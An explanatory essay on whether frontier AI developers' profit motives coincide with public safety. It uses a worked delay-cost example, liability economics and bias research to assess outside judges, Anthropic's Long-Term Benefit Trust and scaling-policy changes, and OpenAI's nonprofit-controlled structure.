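# Who should judge whether an AI developer's commercial interests coincide with public safety

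## The claim that profit and safety coincide

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell these models and also make the initial decision about whether each one is safe enough to sell. Developers often say that these two roles fit together because what is good for the business is good for public safety. Outsiders have little to check if this is always true, but if it is even sometimes false, someone has to notice when. The developer is badly placed to do so because its judgement is a self-interested assessment, meaning a judgement about safety made by someone who gains or loses money depending on the answer.

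The claim has three common forms. The customer argument is that buyers pay for safe products. A hospital, for example, will not renew its contract for a model that leaks patient records, so the careful developer wins the sale. The penalty argument is that fear of lawsuits and bad press keeps a developer careful even where customers would not notice a problem. The influence argument is that commercial success pays for safety research, and that governments and rivals listen more to a company with a leading model than to one that has fallen behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version of the claim.

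Each argument has some force. Customers pay to avoid harms that fall on them, but they have much less reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a third party's network. The influence argument can justify almost any release, since every release brings in revenue and revenue is supposed to be good for safety. It supports holding back only when someone has measured the influence gained and compared it with the risk added. The penalty argument is the easiest to test with numbers.

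### A worked example

"Coincide" here means that the same decision is best for both the developer and the public. They do not have to value safety equally, and they rarely do. Invented round figures are enough to show when their interests coincide.

Suppose a firm could delay the release of a new model to test it further. The delay would cost the firm $2bn in lost sales and cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would cost the public $5tn, so the reduced risk is worth $5bn to the public (0.1% of $5tn). That is more than the $2bn in lost sales, so the public should want the delay. But however bad the disaster, the firm's owners can lose no more than the firm is worth, say $900bn. The reduced risk is therefore worth at most $0.9bn to them, which is less than the lost sales, so the firm does not want the delay even though it accepts the same facts as the public.

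To put it generally, let *c* be the cost of the delay, *r* the cut in the probability of disaster, *H* the harm to the public and *V* the value of the firm. The public gains from delay when *r* × *H* is greater than *c*. The firm gains when *r* × *V* is greater than *c*. If the firm is worth less than the harm it could do, the two interests diverge when

*r* × *V* < *c* < *r* × *H*,

that is, when the cost of delay lies between the two expected losses. Outside that band the claim is true. A delay costing $500m would suit both sides, and both would reject one costing $6bn. This is why a list of occasions on which safety turned out to be good business, however long and however accurate, cannot settle the matter. Cheap precautions will fill the list, and the disputed decisions are the expensive ones.

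Adding reputational damage to legal liability does not raise the maximum amount the owners can lose. Departing customers and court judgments both reduce the same $900bn, and the owners' combined losses cannot exceed that amount.

The example assumes that the delay costs the public exactly what it costs the firm, but in practice the public's cost could be lower or higher. If customers buy from a rival in the meantime, much of the firm's loss is the rival's gain, so the public loses less than $2bn and the band of disagreement widens. If the model would benefit people by more than they pay for it, the public loses more. A firm could then even be more cautious than the public would like, but with losses of $5tn for the public and $900bn for the firm, the delay would have to cost the public over five and a half times what it costs the firm. Rivals can also reduce the benefit of a delay, because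 one that hands the market to a less careful company cuts the overall risk by less than 0.1 point, and perhaps not at all.

The example also assumes that the firm counts only its own losses. Some firms are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Directors who gave the $5tn its full weight would choose the delay. Somebody would also have to check whether directors do so with $2bn at stake.

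So far everyone has agreed that the delay would cut the chance of disaster by 0.1 points. If the firm's risk team instead concludes that the cut would be only 0.03 points, the delay is worth $1.5bn to the public, less than it costs, and releasing without delay appears right for both the firm and the public.

| Estimated cut in risk | Worth to the public | Worth to the firm | Is a $2bn delay worthwhile? |
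|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 points | $1.5bn | $0.27bn | For neither |
| 0.1 points | $5bn | $0.9bn | For the public only |
| 0.3 points | $15bn | $2.7bn | For both |

With these figures, the two sides disagree whenever the estimate falls between 0.04 and about 0.22 points. Experience will not correct the estimate in time, because a release without incident is as consistent with 0.03 as with 0.1. Whoever sets the estimate therefore decides whether the firm's interest conflicts with the public's. A firm that estimates 0.1 and releases anyway has knowingly put its own interest first, but one that estimates 0.03 can say in good faith that there was no conflict.

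### The judgment-proof problem

The cap on the firm's loss is an example of an old problem in the economics of law. A party is "judgment proof" when it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects people's behaviour before an accident happens. In its simplest example, a person with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, because either takes everything. In a larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets plans a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

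In the underlying model, care costs *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as care rises. If an accident causes a loss *L*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets *y* are less than *L* instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Extra care reduces the injurer's expected loss by less than it reduces society's, so the injurer takes too little care, and with few enough assets takes none.

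That result holds under strict liability, where injurers pay whenever they cause harm. Under a negligence rule they pay only if they took less than due care. Shavell found the problem less severe there, because taking due care removes the liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. Suppose the AI firm's chance of causing a disaster is 0.3 per cent without the delay and 0.2 per cent with it, and that its whole $900bn exposure consists of court judgments. Under strict liability the delay saves the firm $0.9bn, as before. If a court would accept the delay as due care and treat release without it as negligence, the delay saves the firm the entire expected judgment of $2.7bn, and the firm waits. This works only if the court can tell what a careful developer would have done and the developer can predict what the court will decide.

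Insurance alone does not close the gap. Someone with $30,000 may sensibly decline to buy $100,000 of cover, because seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses they could never have paid themselves. A legislature can make cover compulsory, which in Shavell's model produces the right level of care if insurers can observe how careful their clients are and price the policy to match. If insurers cannot observe this, a fully covered client has no financial reason to take care, which can be worse than having no insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found the same trade-off and noted that financial requirements may also exclude some parties with low assets who ought to be allowed to take part; an asset requirement of $5tn would exclude nearly every company in the world.

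The 1986 paper's other remedies include direct safety regulation, which is only as good as the regulator's ability to write suitable rules, and criminal penalties, which can deter people whom the loss of money would not but are costly to impose. Nearly all of these remedies depend on an insurer, a regulator or a court being able to tell how careful the firm has been, so liability law does not remove the need for an outside judge.

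The penalty argument still applies to smaller harms. A firm worth $900bn can pay in full for a leaked database or a run of bad medical advice, so the threat of a lawsuit can give it a reason to prevent them. The cap on what a firm can pay matters for disasters, which are also the harms that make people worry about frontier models in particular.

### How honest insiders can err

The judgment-proof problem can lead a firm to a bad decision even when its estimate of the risk is sound. The estimate may also be wrong without anyone lying. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several co-authors, studied self-serving bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side.

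Their experiments used a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000, with two participants playing the two sides. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture slides (Autor, 2006), describes the 1995 version. Both players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a bonus. They then had thirty minutes to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Some participants learned their role before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making their guess. The pairs who knew their roles from the start had more trouble settling, as we would expect if people read evidence in favor of their own side.

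*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' guesses across this series of experiments were on average almost twice as high as defendants', and then tests a way to remove the bias. The test used the same lawsuit with 98 MBA students, in 49 pairs, whose results counted towards a course grade. In the 26 ordinary pairs, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap there was $4,676, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only 4 per cent of pairs failed to settle.

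A simple warning did not have this effect. In earlier work by the same group, people who were told about the bias expected to find it in their opponent but thought they were immune. This suggests that reminding staff to be objective is a weak safeguard for a developer to rely on.

These numbers are uncertain because the groups were small and because students who have just listed their weaknesses may guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their roles early again settled less often, and self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data shifted most of the credibility to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still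 considered the replication a success. Together, the two experiments seem to give stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

Professional experience does not seem to remove self-serving bias. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report the bias in a field study of contract negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier research in which both lawyers and law students, on average, made self-serving judgements of fairness once they represented a client.

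A modest bias would change the decision in the worked example. If the true cut in risk is 0.07 points, the delay is worth $3.5bn to the public. An estimate half that size would put its value at $1.75bn, too little to justify waiting. A developer's risk team also has a harder task than the students had. The students had to guess a definite award and were rewarded for accuracy, but nobody can check the team's estimate against a disaster that has not happened.

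The closest professional parallel is the company auditor. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), published after a run of American financial scandals, proposed moral seduction theory, which holds that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. An auditor who wants to approve the accounts examines unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, without deciding to mislead anyone. If the theory is right, penalties for fraud will miss much of the problem, because they deter people who know they are cheating.

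Some experimental evidence suggests that a conflict of interest can bias what people believe as well as what they say. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared participants' public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party swayed both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. If they had only been saying what suited a client, their private judgments would have been more accurate.

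The accounting profession did not accept the diagnosis. Companies hire and pay their auditors and can fire them (*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, MIT Sloan Management Review). The profession's American institute acknowledges this pressure but maintains that auditors can still be independent enough for people to rely on them. Nelson, replying to the 2006 theory, urged reformers to trust the profession and gather more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier. Nelson was right that more data was needed, because a theory of what auditors fail to notice in themselves does not show how many audits are wrong. Better evidence on how payment affects auditors came later, from an experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat.

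### The reply on behalf of insiders

Developers can reasonably answer that the people inside know the most. They trained the model, have seen it fail, and can run tests that no outsider can. A somewhat biased judge who understands a lot may produce a better estimate than an unbiased one who understands little. For this reason, regulators in other industries have let a manufacturer's employees make safety findings on their behalf, a practice called delegated certification. The debiasing experiment also offers insiders some encouragement, because the students who wrote out the case against themselves were still insiders.

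*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concedes that many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so publishing more will not by itself let the public judge. It concludes that outside experts should have deep and secure access to what is not public, because companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. A developer can pass on much of what it knows by sharing its test results and letting an outsider question its staff, but if it judges that evidence itself, it still has an interest in the result.

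Outsiders have interests too. An auditor may want to be hired again, and rivals gain when a competitor is delayed. Public officials may come to serve the industry they supervise, which is known as regulatory capture. They may also be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for delaying a useful product. Some of the people who argue for auditing could also gain from it. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and of UL Solutions, a product-testing company, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and a requirement for audits could bring such organisations work. Having something to gain does not make their argument wrong, and the same is true of developers. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry.

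A search for a judge with no interests at all will probably fail. The practical task is to find out which outcome a judge's interests favor, and what the judge can see and do despite them.

### Six questions to ask about any judge

The same six questions apply to a trust inside the company, a paid auditor, a public agency or a court.

1. Who appoints the judge? A developer that can choose among assessors can choose one who is likely to settle on 0.03, and can replace one who settled on 0.1.

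2. Who pays? Under an auditee-pays arrangement the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer, as in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues call for an urgent search for alternatives.

3. What can the judge see? Someone with only public material has to take most of the developer's estimate on trust. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer for a period, can examine the tests behind it.

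4. Who controls publication? Editorial control is the power to decide what a published assessment says. Where assessments draw on non-public information, Brundage and colleagues write, developers can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication.

5. What follows from a bad finding? In the worked example the firm is $1.1bn better off releasing at once, so a finding against release will change its decision only if ignoring that finding would cost the firm more than $1.1bn.

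6. What are the judge's own interests? They may be fees, a future job in the industry, votes, publicity, or shares in the developer, and the judge may honestly believe that none of them makes any difference.

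## Anthropic's trust and its safety policy

Anthropic argues that its commercial success serves its safety mission but accepts that the two can conflict. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to deal with these conflicts and, in effect, to judge the company. The trust is a small body whose members own no stock in Anthropic and elect most of its board.

### Why Anthropic thinks success serves safety

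Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it wrote that public benefit and commercial success are "often strongly synergistic" because safety research requires frontier models and sales help to pay for them. Anthropic also hopes to draw its rivals into a "race to the top", and thinks it can do so only as a viable competitor. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped to design the trust as the company's outside counsel, put the founders' view more strongly in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, writing that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

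In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it will commit 5 per cent of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The public would then share in some of the gains from Anthropic's growth, but the fund has no bearing on whether a particular release is safe. Anthropic also owns the fund outright, so it cannot act as a check on the company.

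Anthropic does not claim that its commercial interests always coincide with public safety. In its 2023 announcement, it limited the synergy to "most of the day-to-day decisions". Anthropic wrote that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge it for harm. It thought such harm might be larger for AI than ever before, and it wanted the trust to deal with extreme events and leave ordinary commercial strategy alone. This fits the worked example, in which the firm and the public agreed about a cheap delay and disagreed about an expensive one.

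Critics reply that a company whose approach to safety depends on staying ahead has little room to stop. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's share prospectus, found that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that models developed this way could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

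The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed conduct by Anthropic that he finds hard to reconcile with its mission, including $500bn of computing deals and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied with his own list of decisions, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology questions very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

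The size of these sacrifices matters, because small ones would settle nothing, but Anthropic's managers chose to make them. The harder case is one in which they would rather go ahead. Holding back is also becoming more expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, against revenue of $33bn in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A pause would hold back revenue without reducing these commitments. But the company held $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, with $69.8bn of the commitments due within twelve months, and its November stock market listing raised roughly another $79bn. It could probably afford to wait some months if its directors chose to.

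### What Delaware law asks of the directors

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a legal form the state created in 2013. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors to balance stockholders' returns, the stated public benefit and the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

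The law does not specify how much weight directors should give each interest. Anthropic tells investors that its directors are protected from liability if they make an informed and disinterested decision that considers all three interests, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). In the worked example, directors who read the risk team's estimate and considered the $5tn would have this protection whether they delayed the model or released it.

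The protection is still useful to directors who want to be careful. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company's apparent worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors of an ordinary corporation would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation has more freedom. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that such a company need not obtain the highest reasonable price when it is up for sale, CNA reported. Anthropic's directors can probably turn down the revenue from a risky release on similar grounds, though the ruling doesn't require them to.

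Under Section 367, only stockholders may take the directors to court over the balance, and they must hold, alone or as a group, at least 2 per cent of the stock or stock worth $2m. Two per cent of a $2tn company is $40bn, so the $2m threshold is the one that matters. At Anthropic's opening price, $2m of stock was about 18,000 shares.

If an attacker used Claude to break into a hospital's network, the hospital might sue for its own losses under ordinary liability law, but it could not ask a court to rule that Anthropic's directors had given too little weight to hospitals. Anthropic said in its 2023 announcement that only stockholders can sue directors, and that the benefit-corporation form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone else. A campaigner with $2m could buy shares and sue as a stockholder, but the outcome would be hard to predict because Delaware courts have decided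 very few cases about public benefit corporations.

### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the duty to balance and calls the company's governance structure "novel". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that an early copy of the prospectus gave a plainer warning: this structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also warned it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

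The early copy also listed among the company's strengths a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". Investors therefore received both a claim that the interests coincide and a warning that they might not. The warning deserves some caution as evidence because companies that go public commonly list every risk they can think of, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News. Anthropic has told its investors that it may put safety ahead of their returns, but that does not show that it will.

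One warning concerns the judgment-proof problem. The damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for Anthropic to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Compulsory insurance, one of the remedies Shavell considered, would be difficult to impose if no insurer will sell it. The company's higher value helps a little. With the shares worth about $2tn, instead of the $900bn in the worked example, cutting the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth up to $2bn to the owners, so they would agree with the public about more delays. But a $5tn disaster would still cost far more than the owners could lose.

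Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The gap is unsurprising, since a share prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares, but there is no equivalent document required to inform the public as candidly.

### How the trust works

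Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address the freedom that the law leaves to directors. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits and no vote on general stockholder business but allows the trustees to elect and remove four of the seven directors. They gained this power in stages. In 2023 they could elect one of five directors, and the number was due to rise to a majority as time passed or as the company raised set amounts of money.

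Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. The company therefore has a say in who judges it but no formal vote. In July 2026 the trustees appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. When announcing the appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company.

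The trustees own no stock, which removes the most obvious reason to prefer a quick release. They do use the company's resources, under an agreement that also gives them access to information. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees may request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but that the company may withhold material to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Even with these limits, the trustees have much better access than the public.

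Access is less useful to a judge who does not know what to ask for. One of the original trustees, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. Bernanke's expertise is in banks and financial crises, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without expertise in AI safety could notice that a chief executive was hiding a report from the board, but they would need technical help to tell whether a delay would cut the risk by 0.03 points or by 0.1.

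The public hears about Anthropic's progress mainly from Anthropic. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to publish every year, the company assesses itself under five headings it chose, and the trust adds a closing commentary. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Delaware law requires a progress report at least every two years, but not an independent audit. The trust need not make any public filings, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. In early October 2026 the trust agreement was still private, and so was a separate voting agreement that loops suggested might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

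If the trustees conclude that a release is unsafe, they cannot forbid it or dismiss the chief executive. They have to persuade the directors they elected to vote against it, or replace them with others who will. Even a majority of the seats may not be enough. As of 7 October 2026, loops reported, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. If the trust's three remaining directors had opposed the other three, Dario Amodei would have had the casting vote, unless he had a conflict of interest.

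The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent committee for nominations and governance. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

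### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees can lose their powers, because under the 2023 terms a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company, and stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, could also go to court to enforce the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues described the supermajority rule as a failsafe for stockholders. An early critical essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, cited the same rule as a reason for doubt. If enough investors can rewrite the trust when they dislike what it does, it can restrain them only until that many object.

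Anthropic had defended the stockholders' power to change the trust when it announced the arrangement. It wrote that the trust was an experiment, that few people get such a design right at the first attempt, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. This is a reasonable argument for being able to repair a new institution, but a weaker one for letting the stockholders do so alone, since the trustees' main job is to restrain the pursuit of stockholders' returns.

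The listing moved much of this power to the founders. The seven co-founders now control a special share, Class F, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and they effectively choose the three directors not chosen by the trust. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block the trust's dissolution, even if every outside investor supports it.

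Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trustees' control in a dispute over holding a model back for a couple of months of extra tests. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way. Both groups have a lot of money at stake. Each founder's holding is worth more than $20bn, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232bn, or about $44m each on average. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but a higher price would also leave them more to give.

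If the entity that holds the Class F share has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which this arrangement ends and the founders' and employees' special shares disappear, International Business Times reports. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust would have full power only after most of the founders had left, which may be too late for the first hard decisions about very powerful models.

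### The pledge to pause

Anthropic has already faced the kind of decision it designed the trust for. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing more powerful models, used to include a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported, under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so the decision now depended on rivals' progress as well as Anthropic's safeguards. Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Calvin listed the change as the abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

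The change follows from Anthropic's version of the claim. If safety depends on staying in front, a pause that lets a less careful rival overtake harms safety. According to Calvin's list, the company said "You can't do safety from second place" after a White House agreement on AI in September 2026. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let in embedded assessors without waiting for other companies, as Amodei has promised, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

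As the worked example showed, if a rival carries on during a delay, the delay can bring so little benefit that even the public would be better off without it. In that situation, the new policy leads to the right decision, unlike the old one.

But a firm loses least by pausing when it has a comfortable lead, so a profit-seeking firm might pause then without any policy. The old pledge mattered most when pausing would hurt the company commercially, and Anthropic gave up that part. Other developers can reason the same way, each continuing because the others will. It also matters a great deal who decides whether a lead is significant, because if Anthropic decides, a team that wants to continue has a reason to see its lead as small.

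Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. He attached no condition about rivals. The February policy allows less caution than he promised, so Anthropic could comply with the policy and still break the promise.

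None of the trust's disclosed powers gives it a vote on a policy of this kind, so it could have blocked the change only through the directors it elects. Yet in 2023 Anthropic had described the trust's purpose in very similar terms, saying it could ensure that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting the race to market first. Anthropic dropped the pledge while the trust was in place. The trustees may have agreed that a unilateral pause had become pointless, or they may have disagreed and chosen not to oppose the board. They have no duty to tell the public which.

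## OpenAI's nonprofit parent and the attorneys general

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a charity. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he had his job back within five days. Two state attorneys general later insisted that the charity stay in control when OpenAI restructured.

### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors did not have to weigh stockholders' returns against the mission. They still had to raise money, and donors such as co-founder Elon Musk, who gave $38m, could not pay for the computing that large models need.

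In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap limited what investors could keep if AI produced enormous profits, but it did little about ordinary commercial pressure. Someone who had invested $10m could collect $1bn before the cap took effect, and until then had the same reasons as any other investor to want a quick release.

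### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. The board reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

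Some people read this as a failure of the check itself and think no board could have won, however well it behaved. The directors owed nothing to investors and had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make employees stay. If the directors had held out, they might have controlled a well-known charity with almost no staff. Many employees also held stakes in the company that would have lost value if it collapsed.

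Others blame the board for giving staff and investors no warning and then barely explaining itself. The board that replaced it hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode, and OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but in a hurry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. It also found that worries about product safety had not prompted their decision, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

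Former directors testified in depositions for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher, said the original mission was "deeply related" to safety, and Courthouse News reports that former board members said they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes. Tasha McCauley described a "culture of lying" and said Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model, according to a trial report reposted by Sarkariforms. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released that model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's expert on nonprofit governance testified that a board could not accept such conduct if it occurred, an opinion based on facts that Musk's side had asked the expert to assume.

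If McCauley is right, a judge inside the company could not rely on what the chief executive told it about safety reviews. That would have been a good reason to dismiss him, and the board should have been able to give it to the staff. The same trial report quotes a former employee, Rosie Campbell, who understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. She was thinking about whether the company would survive, and the directors had given her little else to consider. Their silence probably weakened their already weak position. A fuller explanation might have kept some employees on their side, though it would not have removed Microsoft's offer or changed the value of the employees' shares.

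### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI next proposed to remove the business from the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. She and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as its parent. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the state's account.

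The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, worth $130bn at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft's share was 27 per cent, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from the size of its stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms of these shares. While the Foundation holds them, it has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not call that power sole, so someone else may have it too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class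 N shares.

The restructuring also ended the cap on investors' profits. The Foundation now holds an ordinary stake instead, which had grown to nearly $200bn by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the deal. This gives the Foundation, as OpenAI's judge, a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees do not have. If a delay cost the owners $2bn, as in the worked example, the Foundation would lose about $0.5bn. Because the money would go to charity and not to the directors, the interest is more respectable, but it is not necessarily weaker. The Foundation has pledged $25bn for health and AI safety, and a director could sincerely regret the medical research that a delay would leave unfunded.

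### What the directors may consider

The attorneys general's most unusual condition limits what the company's directors may consider when they decide safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation must ordinarily balance stockholders' returns against other interests. On these issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". In the worked example, they could not use the $2bn cost to the owners as a reason to refuse the delay.

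The directors could still refuse it on other grounds. A director who believes the influence argument will reason that losing $2bn of sales also harms the mission. The condition stops directors from considering the owners' interest, but it allows the influence argument, which often leads to the same decision. The condition also doesn't help when the risk estimate is wrong. Given an estimate of 0.03 points, even directors who considered only the public would release the model.

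It also matters which decisions count as safety issues. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Cutting the budget for monitoring models during tests, for example, could be classed as a cost issue or a safety issue. If the company treats it as a cost issue, its directors may again weigh the stockholders' returns.

### The Safety and Security Committee

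The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has the power to stop a release. It was a weak check when OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, because Altman was one of its four members and it could only make recommendations to the full board. The Decoder reports that OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight body without him in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were a retired general, a former Sony general counsel and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat.

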